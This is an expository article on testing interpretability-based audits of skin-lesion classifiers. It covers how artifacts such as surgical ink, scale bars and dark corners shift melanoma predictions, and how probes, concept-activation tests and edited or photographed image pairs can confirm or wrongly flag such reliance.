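# Dermatology artifact audits as a test of interpretability-based model auditing

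## Artifacts in skin lesion images and what an audit must show

A dermatology artifact audit checks whether the output of a program that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs depends on the lesion or on artifacts. An artifact is anything in the image that is not part of the skin disease, such as a ruler, an ink mark or a dark corner. Many audits use interpretability methods, which are techniques for working out how a trained model arrives at its output. These methods can give wrong answers, and for most models nobody has an independent way to tell. Errors are easier to detect with skin images, because a person can see a ruler, label it, and take the photograph again without it. Dermatology audits can therefore test the interpretability methods as well as the diagnostic programs.

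### Dermoscopy and image classifiers

Dermatologists examine suspicious lesions through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies and lights the skin while reducing reflection from it. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read the image by naming structures such as a pigment network, streaks, dots or blood vessels, then either recognising the overall pattern or scoring the features, for example with a seven-point checklist.

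Doctors examining a skin lesion often have to decide whether it is a melanoma or a melanocytic nevus. Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment, and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same cells. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) reports that nevi are usually symmetric in colour and structure, that melanomas are usually chaotic, and that simple surgery can cure a melanoma at an early stage. Some early melanomas look like nevi, though, so a doctor may miss a melanoma or remove harmless moles.

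Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the reader calls melanoma, and specificity is the share of benign lesions the reader calls benign. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity. Primary care physicians reached 49.5% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed about half the melanomas.

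Most image classifiers in dermoscopy are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers, called its activations. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) splits a network at any chosen layer into a feature extractor, which computes the activations from the image, and a head, which computes the output from the activations. A white-box audit has access to the model's internals and can examine these activations, while a black-box audit is limited to images and outputs.

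For a choice between melanoma and benign, the last layer can produce a single number called the logit. A standard formula converts a logit *z* into a probability of melanoma:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a threshold converts the probability into a diagnosis. Researchers often report changes in the logit because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Raising the logit by 2 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if the logit starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it starts at 4.

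Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that a melanoma classifier can reach a high AUC for the wrong reasons. If the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, ink may be correlated with melanoma in both, and a model that uses the ink will have a higher AUC.

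Four image collections recur in this work:

- ISIC, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, keeps a public archive of over 500,000 images from clinics around the world; its 2019 challenge set, widely used for training, has 25,331.
- HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia in seven diagnostic categories, with pathology confirming more than half of the lesions.
- Derm7pt contains 1,011 images from a published atlas of dermoscopy, with labels for the seven-point checklist.
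- DDI, or Diverse Dermatology Images, consists of clinical photographs with diagnoses and Fitzpatrick skin types (a six-level scale of skin colour), according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*.

HAM10000 is one of the sources of the ISIC 2019 dataset, so it is not an external test set for a model trained on ISIC 2019.

### Why artifacts go with diagnoses

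*DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels seven kinds of artifact in 19,000 of the ISIC 2019 images: hair (56.8% of images), bubbles in the contact gel (37.2%), dark corners (32.7%), ruler markings (20.3%), gel borders, ink markings and coloured adhesive patches. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) covers all 25,331 images and counts 9,187 with dark corners, 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink. By that count, under 14% of images contain rulers. Part of the difference may come from DermArtifactDB's rule that a single visible graduation mark is enough to label an image as having a ruler.

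Some of these objects correlate with the diagnosis because of how doctors work. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often with malignant lesions for reasons unrelated to how the lesions look. Ink is similar because clinicians use it to outline areas of interest. Pahde and colleagues describe the resulting pattern in ISIC 2019, where rulers and skin markers appear beside malignant lesions and colourful band-aids near benign ones. The band-aid link need not have a medical reason, since a single clinic that photographed mostly moles and happened to use patches would be enough to produce it.

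Dark corners can hint at the diagnosis less directly, by revealing which clinic took the image. They come from the round optics of the dermatoscope, and *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) notes that a photographer can remove them with the camera's zoom. The shape of the dark ring differs between devices and hence between clinics, which is why Attia and Mukherjee call it a hidden site label. Clinics also see different patients. In HAM10000, the Austrian images come from a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, and the Australian ones come from a primary care practice. A model that can tell the clinics apart can therefore use that difference to help predict the diagnosis.

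A shortcut is a feature that a model has learned to use and that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Shortcuts also arise outside dermatology. *ShortKit-ML* lists chest drains, laterality markers and rulers among the visible artifacts that radiology and pathology models can use in place of clinical signs.

### Correlated, encoded, relied upon

Auditors tend to conflate three claims about an artifact, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A hypothetical example involving ink illustrates the differences.

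Suppose a training set holds 200 melanomas and 800 nevi, and doctors have inked 40 of the melanomas and 16 of the nevi. Melanomas make up 20% of all the images but 71% of the inked ones. Ink is therefore correlated with melanoma in these photographs, and anyone can establish this by counting, before a model exists.

After a classifier is trained on the set, an auditor can record its activations on inked and clean images and fit a linear probe, a linear model that predicts from the activations whether ink is present. If the probe is right on 95% of new images, the classifier has encoded the ink. This is unsurprising, because ink makes a sharp violet line on skin, and a network that responds to colours and edges will probably encode some information about it whether or not the later layers use it.

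A model relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. Suppose an auditor takes an image of a nevus with no ink and a logit of −1.5, adds ink beside the nevus, and runs the classifier again. If the logit rises to 0.8, the probability of melanoma rises from 0.18 to 0.69 and, at a threshold of 0.5, the diagnosis changes to melanoma. If the logit stays near −1.5 across many such images, the model does not rely on the ink, however accurately the probe detected it. The auditor has to place the ink carefully, because ink drawn across the lesion also hides part of it.

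*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a language model can use a property only if it can be extracted from the model's activations, but that being extractable does not mean the property is used. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could recover, with high accuracy, properties that the model's task did not require. A probe can also score well because the probe itself is flexible. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts an experiment in which probes reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task with randomly assigned labels.

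Medical images give the same result. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) studied a skin condition classifier that performed unequally across ages at identifying acne. Age was correlated with acne, as patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model also encoded age, which the researchers could predict from its activations with an average error of 9.6 years. They then trained many versions of the model with more or less age information in the activations, and the inequality did not change systematically (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). A weak effect is still possible at that p-value, and the test measured only inequality between age groups, which is a narrower question than whether the model relied on age.

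Among the researchers' chest X-ray models that encoded age to about the same degree, those trained on balanced data showed a 1.6% disparity in performance per decade of life, and those trained on biased data showed 47%. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about the harm from how much age information a model held.

The audit set (the images used in the audit) can also mislead. Its correlations between artifacts and diagnoses may differ from those in the training data. If melanoma is more common among inked lesions than clean ones in the audit set, a good classifier that ignores ink will still give inked images higher scores on average. Comparing inked with clean images of different lesions therefore cannot show whether the classifier uses ink.

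### Four verdicts, and the step before them

An audit has four possible outcomes, because a model may or may not rely on an artifact, and in either case the audit may or may not flag it.

| | Audit flags the ink | Audit does not flag the ink |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on ink** | Correct detection | Missed shortcut |
| **Model does not rely on ink** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them, then tested three types of explanation. The explanations were ineffective at revealing this reliance when the user did not know which artifact to look for, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a background blur. Attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by their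 contribution to the output, also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

An auditor who has tested a method only on models with shortcuts cannot know its false alarm rate, since a method that flags everything would pass that test perfectly. Auditors need to measure both the sensitivity and the specificity of the method. A missed shortcut stays in the model used on patients. False alarms can also do harm by prompting unnecessary repairs. Pahde and colleagues warn that suppressing one concept inside a model may harm valid concepts entangled with it.

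The table applies once someone has identified the ink as a possible artifact. Often nobody has, and the auditor must first search for candidates, for instance by looking for groups of images on which the model behaves unusually. Unusual behaviour may reflect sound medical reasoning that the model seldom uses, so Pahde and colleagues want domain experts to inspect the candidates. The experts determine whether a feature belongs to the disease, but the auditor still has to change the feature and observe the output to confirm that the model relies on it.

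Three families of method serve these purposes:

- An attribution map is a picture that scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to the model's output. It shows where the model found its evidence, and a person must then decide what the highlighted region means.
- Concept tests look for a direction in the activations that separates images with a concept, such as ink, from images without it. They then measure whether moving the activations in that direction raises the melanoma score.
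- Counterfactual images are versions of an image altered in order to change, or to test, the classifier's output. They come closest to the definition of reliance, provided that the alteration leaves everything else alone.

### What makes skin images a testbed

An auditor can start with physical checks, such as drawing ink on the skin, wiping it off or moving the ruler, and photograph the same lesion before and after the change. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports this kind of comparison for surgical markings. Few features inside other kinds of model can be tested this directly.

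Expert annotators are also available, and they agree on most artifacts. For DermArtifactDB, a dermatologist and a computer vision researcher separately judged whether an artifact was present in 10,711 cases. They agreed on 94.3%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was 1.00 for patches and 0.98 for rulers but only 0.69 for gel borders. These labels may still contain errors, because both annotators could see the output of two automatic detectors and, outside one small dataset, mostly did not review labels on which the detectors agreed. In that dataset, the 200-image PH2 collection from Portugal, 5.5% of the labels on which the detectors agreed contradicted independent expert labels.

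Finally, an auditor can test a model on outside datasets in which the artifacts occur at very different rates. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found dark corners in 92.0% of PH2 images and 1.7% of Derm7pt images, against 32.7% in ISIC 2019. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses these differences by training on ISIC 2019 and testing on PH2, Derm7pt and a further set of clinical photographs. A classifier that relies on dark corners should do worse where they no longer correlate with the diagnosis. But cameras and patients also differ between datasets, so a drop in performance gives the auditor reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't identify which one.

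## Establishing that a classifier relies on an artifact

An auditor can check an interpretability method with a known-answer test, which applies the method to a model whose reliance on an artifact is already known. Researchers must first establish that reliance without using the method under test. They do this in several ways, some of which give much stronger evidence than others. They photograph lesions with and without the artifact, edit the artifact into or out of existing images, or plant it in the training images. They also remove the lesion from the images, or switch to another dataset, and measure how well the classifier still performs.

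### The same lesions with and without ink

In 2018 Winkler's group at Heidelberg University tested whether surgical ink affects a classifier with European approval as a medical device. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* covers 130 melanocytic lesions, of which 107 were nevi and 23 were melanomas. The group photographed the lesions with and without gentian violet, the dye in surgical skin markers. They then cropped the images by hand to cut out the ink. This gave three sets of 130 images for a convolutional network that had learned from more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

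| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 nevi) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network mistook 41 more of the same 107 nevi for melanoma when the images showed ink markings. Of the lesions it called melanoma, 22 of 39 were melanomas in the unmarked images, compared with 23 of 81 in the marked ones. The increase in false alarms is not plausibly due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for specificity was 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it. The rise in sensitivity from 95.7% to 100% means little, because it comes from a single melanoma.

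The small drop in AUC understates the ink's harm. AUC depends on how the network ranks the lesions within one set, and every lesion in the marked set had ink. If ink raised all 130 scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same while many nevi crossed the threshold. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, the ranking would also get worse, because a marked nevus could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

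A second photograph also differs from the first in angle and lighting, and such differences can change a classifier's output. *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (2021) reports that all four networks it tested were susceptible to small image changes. *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* describes an experiment in which artificial changes such as rotation and zoom switched the diagnosis 3.5% to 12.2% of the time. At the upper rate, about 13 of the 107 nevi would switch, and the net change would probably be smaller because some would switch in each direction. The Heidelberg group saw a net change of 41.

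For an artifact with a weaker effect, that margin could disappear. The auditor would then need a third photograph of each lesion, a retake without ink, to measure how much a retake changes the logit *z* by itself:

effect of ink = average(*z*<sub>ink</sub> − *z*<sub>plain</sub>) − average(*z*<sub>retake</sub> − *z*<sub>plain</sub>)

The marked images in the Heidelberg pairs may not all be photographs of ink on skin. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which reused the images, reports that the group drew on the skin and took a new picture for some lesions, and added the marking electronically for others. If so, the 41 extra false alarms combine the effects of real and digital ink.

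Cropping must have done more than remove the ink, because removing the ink alone would have returned the network to about 17 false alarms, not 3. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change may have helped. Comparing unmarked with marked images therefore gives better evidence about the ink.

The group also made attribution maps, which linked the blue markings to the classifier's false alarms. In effect this was a small known-answer test, and the maps passed it. But the test included no classifier that ignored the markings, so it could not show whether the maps would have wrongly indicated that such a classifier relied on them.

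### Scale bars and dark corners

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally superimposed six scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They then ran Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier from FotoFinder, on the images. Without a scale bar, it classified 13 nevi as malignant, a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the bars reduced specificity to between 43.9% and 0%, which means it classified between 60 and all 107 of the nevi as malignant.

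Sensitivity stayed between 87.0% and 95.7%, so with the worst bar, which made the network call every nevus a melanoma, it still called at least one melanoma benign. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to guessing. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the AUC, so at least one bar also changed how the network ranked the lesions.

The other two bars caused no significant drop in specificity, so an auditor who tested only those two would have concluded that the network did not rely on rulers. People call all of these bars rulers, but a network may respond to one manufacturer's design and not another's, so an audit should include each design that the clinics use.

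Researchers have also tested Moleanalyzer-pro with dark corners. They started with images of 233 lesions without dark corners, 60 malignant and 173 benign, and made copies with small, medium and large ones. *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset* (2022) illustrates these three grades as covering 7%, 25% and 50% of the image. According to *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, the small and medium corners made little difference, but the large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 21. The AUC barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.962, which would be expected if the dark corners raised most scores by a similar amount.

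These experiments show that the networks relied on the artifacts, but not why. Winkler's group suggested that marked melanomas may have been common in the training images, which would make the ink a shortcut. Their experiment could not test this because it used a network that was already trained. Alternatively, the network may have learned to treat blue and grey as suspicious because they can be inside a lesion, and responded to violet ink for the same reason.

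A network can even respond to an artifact that was absent from its training images. For *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues trained a network on images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that had them. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly because the network then recognised more of the benign lesions. They concluded that it had learned to ignore the corners instead of treating them as melanoma. But the first network's training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned to link them with melanoma, and its errors look more like a reaction to something unfamiliar.

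A known-answer test of an interpretability method only requires the method to detect that the classifier's output depends on the artifact, so the cause of that dependence may not matter. The cause does matter for repairing the classifier. Balancing the training data would help if the classifier learned a correlation, but if the artifact is an unfamiliar object, the training data needs more examples of it.

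### What an edit changes besides the artifact

Editing existing images is cheaper than photographing patients again, and an auditor can edit thousands of archived images. A simple overlay also leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, which a second photograph cannot do. But an edit may change more than the artifact, especially when the auditor is removing the artifact rather than adding it.

To remove an artifact, the auditor must know which pixels belong to it. Wegley and colleagues provide masks that mark these pixels in the ISIC 2019 images. Annotators drew the ink masks by hand, and three reviewers checked them. For hair and rulers, a network called ChimeraNet produced the first masks, and people corrected them where necessary. In an earlier evaluation on HAM10000, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly but had a Jaccard index of only 0.65, which is the area where the predicted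 and true masks overlap divided by the area covered by either. The accuracy is higher because most pixels are neither hair nor ruler. Uncorrected masks could therefore leave pieces of a ruler in the image.

The dataset also puts hair and rulers in the same mask file. An auditor who removes everything in that mask will not know whether the hair or the ruler changed the output.

The next step is inpainting, in which software fills the gap with invented skin. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* warns that this may paint over features that matter for diagnosis, and that there is usually no image of the real skin to compare with the result.

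Simulation can supply a matching image without the artifact. In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues built a three-dimensional model of skin and lesions at the US Food and Drug Administration. The software can place a ruler or dark frame in the scene before rendering, so the same light falls on the artifact and the skin. It can then render the same scene without the artifact, and it produces an exact mask.

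They used these pairs to test two standard inpainting methods on dark corners of different sizes. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the repaired image with the true one:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*M*² / *E*)

Here *M* is the largest possible pixel value and *E* is the mean squared error, so a higher number means a better repair. With one removal method, the average fell from 32.46 for tiny dark corners to 28.80 for medium ones, which means roughly 2.3 times as much squared error. Removing larger artifacts thus leaves more damage, which a classifier may respond to.

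OASIS contains 48,642 simulated images with masks, but an auditor would have to use them carefully. Rulers, calibration charts and dark frames appear only with small lesions, as they tend to in patient images, so comparing all the ruler images with all the others would mix the effects of the ruler and lesion size. Comparing the two versions of each scene avoids this. The simulator also adds blood vessels, but it thins a layer of the skin to make them more visible, so two things change at once. Dermatologists use blood vessels in diagnosis, so a melanoma classifier may also have good reason to respond to them.

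Sizikova and colleagues tested the simulated images on lesion segmentation (outlining the lesion) and chose not to test diagnosis, because no biopsy can confirm what a simulated lesion is. A test of reliance would not need the diagnosis, since it only measures whether the artifact changes the classifier's output. The bigger obstacle is that simulated images differ from patient images, so a classifier might react to a ruler in one kind of image and not the other.

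They also used the simulated pairs to train InstructPix2Pix, a program that edits pictures according to written instructions, and applied it to real patient images. It removed hair, blood vessels and dark frames but did poorly with rulers and calibration charts. This limits its use to auditors, because scale bars affected Moleanalyzer-pro's classifications.

Adding an artifact avoids having to invent the skin hidden beneath one. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to insert single artifacts into skin images and make controlled pairs. They used the ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2 datasets. The classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to other artifacts. The ink and ruler findings agree with the Heidelberg results and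 extend them to classifiers built on public data.

Insertion can still go wrong. An artifact pasted into a finished image may have an unnaturally sharp edge, as Sizikova and colleagues found when comparing earlier methods of adding dark corners with their own. An object placed over the lesion hides part of it. A diffusion model may also make changes elsewhere in the image that are too slight for a person to notice. One precaution is to subtract the effect of a matched control, such as a skin-coloured shape of the same size in the same place.

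### Planting an artifact before training

Researchers can also try to build a classifier that relies on a chosen artifact, rather than using an existing one as in the experiments so far. They insert the artifact into some of the training images, more often in one class than the other, and train a classifier on the result. For comparison, they train a second classifier on images where the artifact is equally common in both classes.

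Researchers can get the same effect by selecting images instead of editing them. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who arranged ISIC images so that coloured patches appeared only with benign lesions. They trained VGG16, a standard network, then inserted patches into images without them and removed patches from images that had them. This showed that the network based its benign predictions partly on the patches. Inserting patches into images of malignant lesions significantly increased the number misdiagnosed, which is more dangerous than misdiagnosing benign lesions because it can leave a cancer untreated.

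The second half of that experiment was necessary because the network may not use a planted artifact. The artifact may be too faint or too rare, or it may disappear when the training software crops and shrinks the images. The network may also be able to classify nearly all the training images correctly from the lesions alone, which leaves little error for the artifact to reduce. An interpretability method that finds no reliance on a planted artifact may therefore be correct.

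A simple calculation shows how large an effect to look for. Let *a* be the share of melanomas with the artifact and *b* the share of benign lesions with it. If the artifact is otherwise unrelated to the appearance of the lesion, then an ideal model that had learned the correlation exactly would give an image with the artifact a logit higher than the same image without it by:

ln[ *a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*)) ]

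In the earlier hypothetical example, doctors had inked 40 of 200 melanomas and 16 of 800 nevi. That makes *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.02, so the expected difference is ln 12.25, or about 2.5. That difference would raise a probability of melanoma from 0.18 to 0.73.

After training, the researchers insert the artifact into new images and measure the actual difference. If it is near 0, the network did not learn to use the artifact. If it is near 2.5, the network relies on the artifact about as much as the data supported, and a larger value means it relies on the artifact more than that. Many networks will fall between 0 and 2.5, so the researchers should decide before the test how large a difference counts as reliance. They should also measure each network they train, because two training runs on the same images can give different results.

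Planting an artifact also leaves the existing ones in the images. A network trained on ISIC 2019 images with an added green square may rely on rulers as well as the square. If an audit method flags rulers, researchers cannot tell whether this is a false alarm unless they have also tested how the network responds to rulers.

Attempts to balance a dataset can introduce a new correlation. When Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues assembled their images without dark corners, they had too few melanomas, so they found 220 suitable ones in another collection, Fitzpatrick 17k. They took only melanomas from it, so anything that distinguishes that collection's pictures, such as colour or resolution, could help a network predict melanoma.

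An audit method that finds planted artifacts may still miss natural ones, because the two may not be alike. A bright square in a fixed position is easy for a network to learn and probably easy for an audit method to find. Real ink markings vary in colour, shape and position, and doctors tend to make them on lesions that already look worrying.

### Removing the lesion

If a network can still diagnose a lesion after it has been removed from the image, the network must be using something else. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesions and trained networks on the skin that remained. Blacking out only the lesion leaves its outline visible, and an irregular outline can be a sign of melanoma, so they also made versions without the border or diameter, in one case by removing the central 70% of the image. The networks still learned to distinguish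 malignant from benign lesions.

The researchers also trained networks only on maps of the structures that dermatologists look for. These networks did worse than the ones that saw only healthy skin. The comparison is uneven, though, because a map leaves out most of a lesion's colour and texture, while a photograph of the surrounding skin keeps all its detail, including any ink or ruler.

Bissoto and colleagues concluded that a model trained on images without the lesion relies strongly on patterns from image acquisition and on other biases in the dataset. This is convincing for such a model, but a network trained on complete images may not use the same patterns, because it can also use the lesion. The experiment shows that the lesion's surroundings are correlated with the diagnosis, but an auditor still has to test whether the classifier that doctors will use relies on them.

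The skin around a lesion may also contain medically relevant information, such as sun damage and signs of age, both of which are related to skin cancer risk. Jin and Ghassemi found that networks trained on whole images did better than networks trained on only the lesion or only the background. The background evidently added something useful, but this comparison doesn't show whether it was medical information such as sun damage or artifacts such as rulers.

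Methods for removing bias may not produce a classifier that ignores artifacts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined such methods in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), and Sizikova and colleagues cite the paper as showing that these methods need more work. A researcher who needs an unbiased classifier for a known-answer test should therefore measure its response to the artifact, whatever method produced it.

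### Testing on outside datasets

Outside datasets let an auditor test a finished classifier on complete, unedited images, but they can differ from the training data in many ways at once. In *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, the training set had 12,360 images from ISIC 2019, and the outside sets ranged from 200 images in PH2 to 872 dermoscopic images in Derm7pt. Two of the outside sets contained ordinary clinical photographs, taken without a dermatoscope. A network trained on dermoscopic images could do badly on those even if it had never learned a shortcut.

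The benign lesions also differed. In ISIC 2019 they included nevi, several kinds of keratosis (a rough or scaly growth), dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. In the outside sets the researchers kept only nevi and benign keratoses. Suppose a classifier raises false alarms on 10% of nevi and 30% of keratoses. Its overall false alarm rate is 14% if one benign lesion in five is a keratosis, and 20% if half are. Its specificity therefore drops from 86% to 80%, even though the classifier is the same and no artifact is involved.

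A classifier can rely on an artifact and still perform well on outside data. If rulers are correlated with melanoma in the outside dataset, as they were in the training data, a network that relies on rulers will do well on both.

An auditor can learn more by predicting the type of error in advance. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found that dark corners are much more common in PH2 than in ISIC 2019, and much rarer in Derm7pt. If a network treats dark corners as a sign of melanoma, it should raise more false alarms on PH2 and miss more melanomas on Derm7pt. Finding both would be better evidence than a general drop in accuracy, although differences in cameras or patients could produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor would have to add dark corners to the Derm7pt images and check whether the network's melanoma scores rise.

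| Source of the answer | What stays fixed | What it establishes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed pairs | The lesion, the patient and the classifier | Whether this classifier's output changes with this artifact on these lesions | Differences between photographs; too few lesions or artifact designs; the cause of the reliance remains unknown |
| Edited images | The original photograph, apart from the edit | Whether the output changes with the edit | Sharp edges, invented skin, hidden parts of the lesion, small changes elsewhere in the image |
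| Planted artifacts | The training method and the original images | How often the artifact appeared with each diagnosis in training; reliance only after a separate test | The network may not learn the artifact; it may use others already in the images; planted artifacts may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Lesion removal | The surrounding skin and the diagnosis | Whether the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis | A network that sees the lesion may not use that information, and some of it may be medically relevant |
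| Outside datasets | The classifier | Whether performance holds up on other images | Cameras, patients and types of lesion change together; the same shortcut may work in both datasets |

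## Testing for a named artifact with concept directions

Edited and photographed pairs show directly whether a classifier's output changes with an artifact. A concept test is a white-box alternative that needs only labelled images with and without the artifact. An auditor can use it for an artifact that is hard to add or remove cleanly, such as a colour shift from a particular camera, and can run it on a finished classifier without retraining. The auditor must know which artifact to test for.

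### The steps of a concept test

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard version, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. An auditor who wants to know whether a melanoma classifier relies on ink would proceed as follows:

1. Collect images with ink and a comparison set without it. They need not come from the training data, and Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30 images of a concept.
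2. Choose a layer of the network, run every image through the network as far as that layer, and record the activations *a*(*x*).
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Its accuracy on new images is the linear probe's result, and indicates whether the layer encodes ink. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector *v* that points from the clean images towards the inked ones. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
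4. For each melanoma image, calculate how fast the melanoma logit changes as the activations move along *v*. This rate is the directional derivative *S*(*x*).
5. Count the melanoma images for which the derivative is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

In symbols:

*S*(*x*) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [*h*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

TCAV score = (melanoma images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all melanoma images)

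Here *h* is the part of the network that computes the logit from the activations, and ∇*h* lists how fast the logit changes with each activation. Steps 4 and 5 depend on the network's output, unlike the probe result in step 3, so in principle a concept that the network encodes but does not use should not get a high score.

A TCAV score of 0.5 is neutral, because a random direction raises the logit about as often as it lowers it. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. If ink raises the logit slightly in every image, the score is 1. If it raises the logit a lot in 60% of images and lowers it slightly in the rest, the score is 0.6.

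Different comparison images produce different CAVs, and so different scores for the same model and concept (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025). Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Using more images makes the CAV steadier, but *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that it does not necessarily make the score steadier. This is probably because the score counts only the signs of the derivatives. When a model does not use an artifact, the derivatives are close to zero, so a slight shift in the CAV can flip many of their signs at once.

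Labelling images for the first step can take a lot of work. Pahde and colleagues suggest in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that auditors start with a few labelled images, compute a CAV, and rank the remaining images by how far their activations extend along it. A person then checks the images at the top of the ranking, corrects their labels and computes a better CAV.

Kim and colleagues also ran a known-answer test. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions of differing reliability. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, while the picture mattered more for cucumbers when the captions were less reliable.

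In this experiment, the researchers scrambled all the pixels outside the caption before computing the caption direction, so their examples contained no recognisable cab or cucumber. In dermatology, by contrast, examples of an artifact often also contain the object being classified. A photograph of surgical ink nearly always contains a lesion, and the lesion is more likely than usual to be a melanoma.

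### A false alarm in a model with two activations

An invented model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer has only two activations. Activation 1, the lesion signal, is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign lesion. Activation 2 is 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. The output is activation 1, so the model encodes the artifact but does not rely on it.

An auditor collects 100 images with the artifact, 80 of them melanomas, and 100 images without it, 20 of them melanomas. The simplest concept direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

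(0.8, 1) − (0.2, 0) = (0.6, 1)

Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.51, 0.86). The output rises one for one with activation 1 and does not change with activation 2, so the derivative along this direction is:

1 × 0.51 + 0 × 0.86 = 0.51

The derivative is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. The auditor would conclude that the model relies on the artifact, although the model ignores it. The score is misleading because the direction labelled "artifact" also points partly towards melanoma, and the output responds to that part.

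If melanomas make up half of each group, the difference of means is (0, 1) and the derivative is 0, which is correct. If the correlation is reversed, so that melanomas make up 20% of the artifact images and 80% of the others, the derivative is −0.51 and the artifact appears to make the model predict benign. All three cases use the same model with different audit sets.

The significance test does not detect this error. Retraining the CAV with new comparison images changes the direction slightly, but if the artifact images always contain more melanomas than the comparison images, the derivative stays positive and the result looks highly significant.

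In an early study, *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied TCAV to a network from a successful entry in the 2017 ISIC challenge. They tested clinical features such as streaks and pigment networks, using labelled images from Derm7pt and PH2, and compared 20 CAVs for each feature with 50 random ones. On Derm7pt, irregular streaks, blue-white veils and other signs of melanoma had high scores for melanoma, while regular streaks and typical pigment networks had high scores for nevi. The researchers reached the reassuring conclusion that the network uses these features much as dermatologists do.

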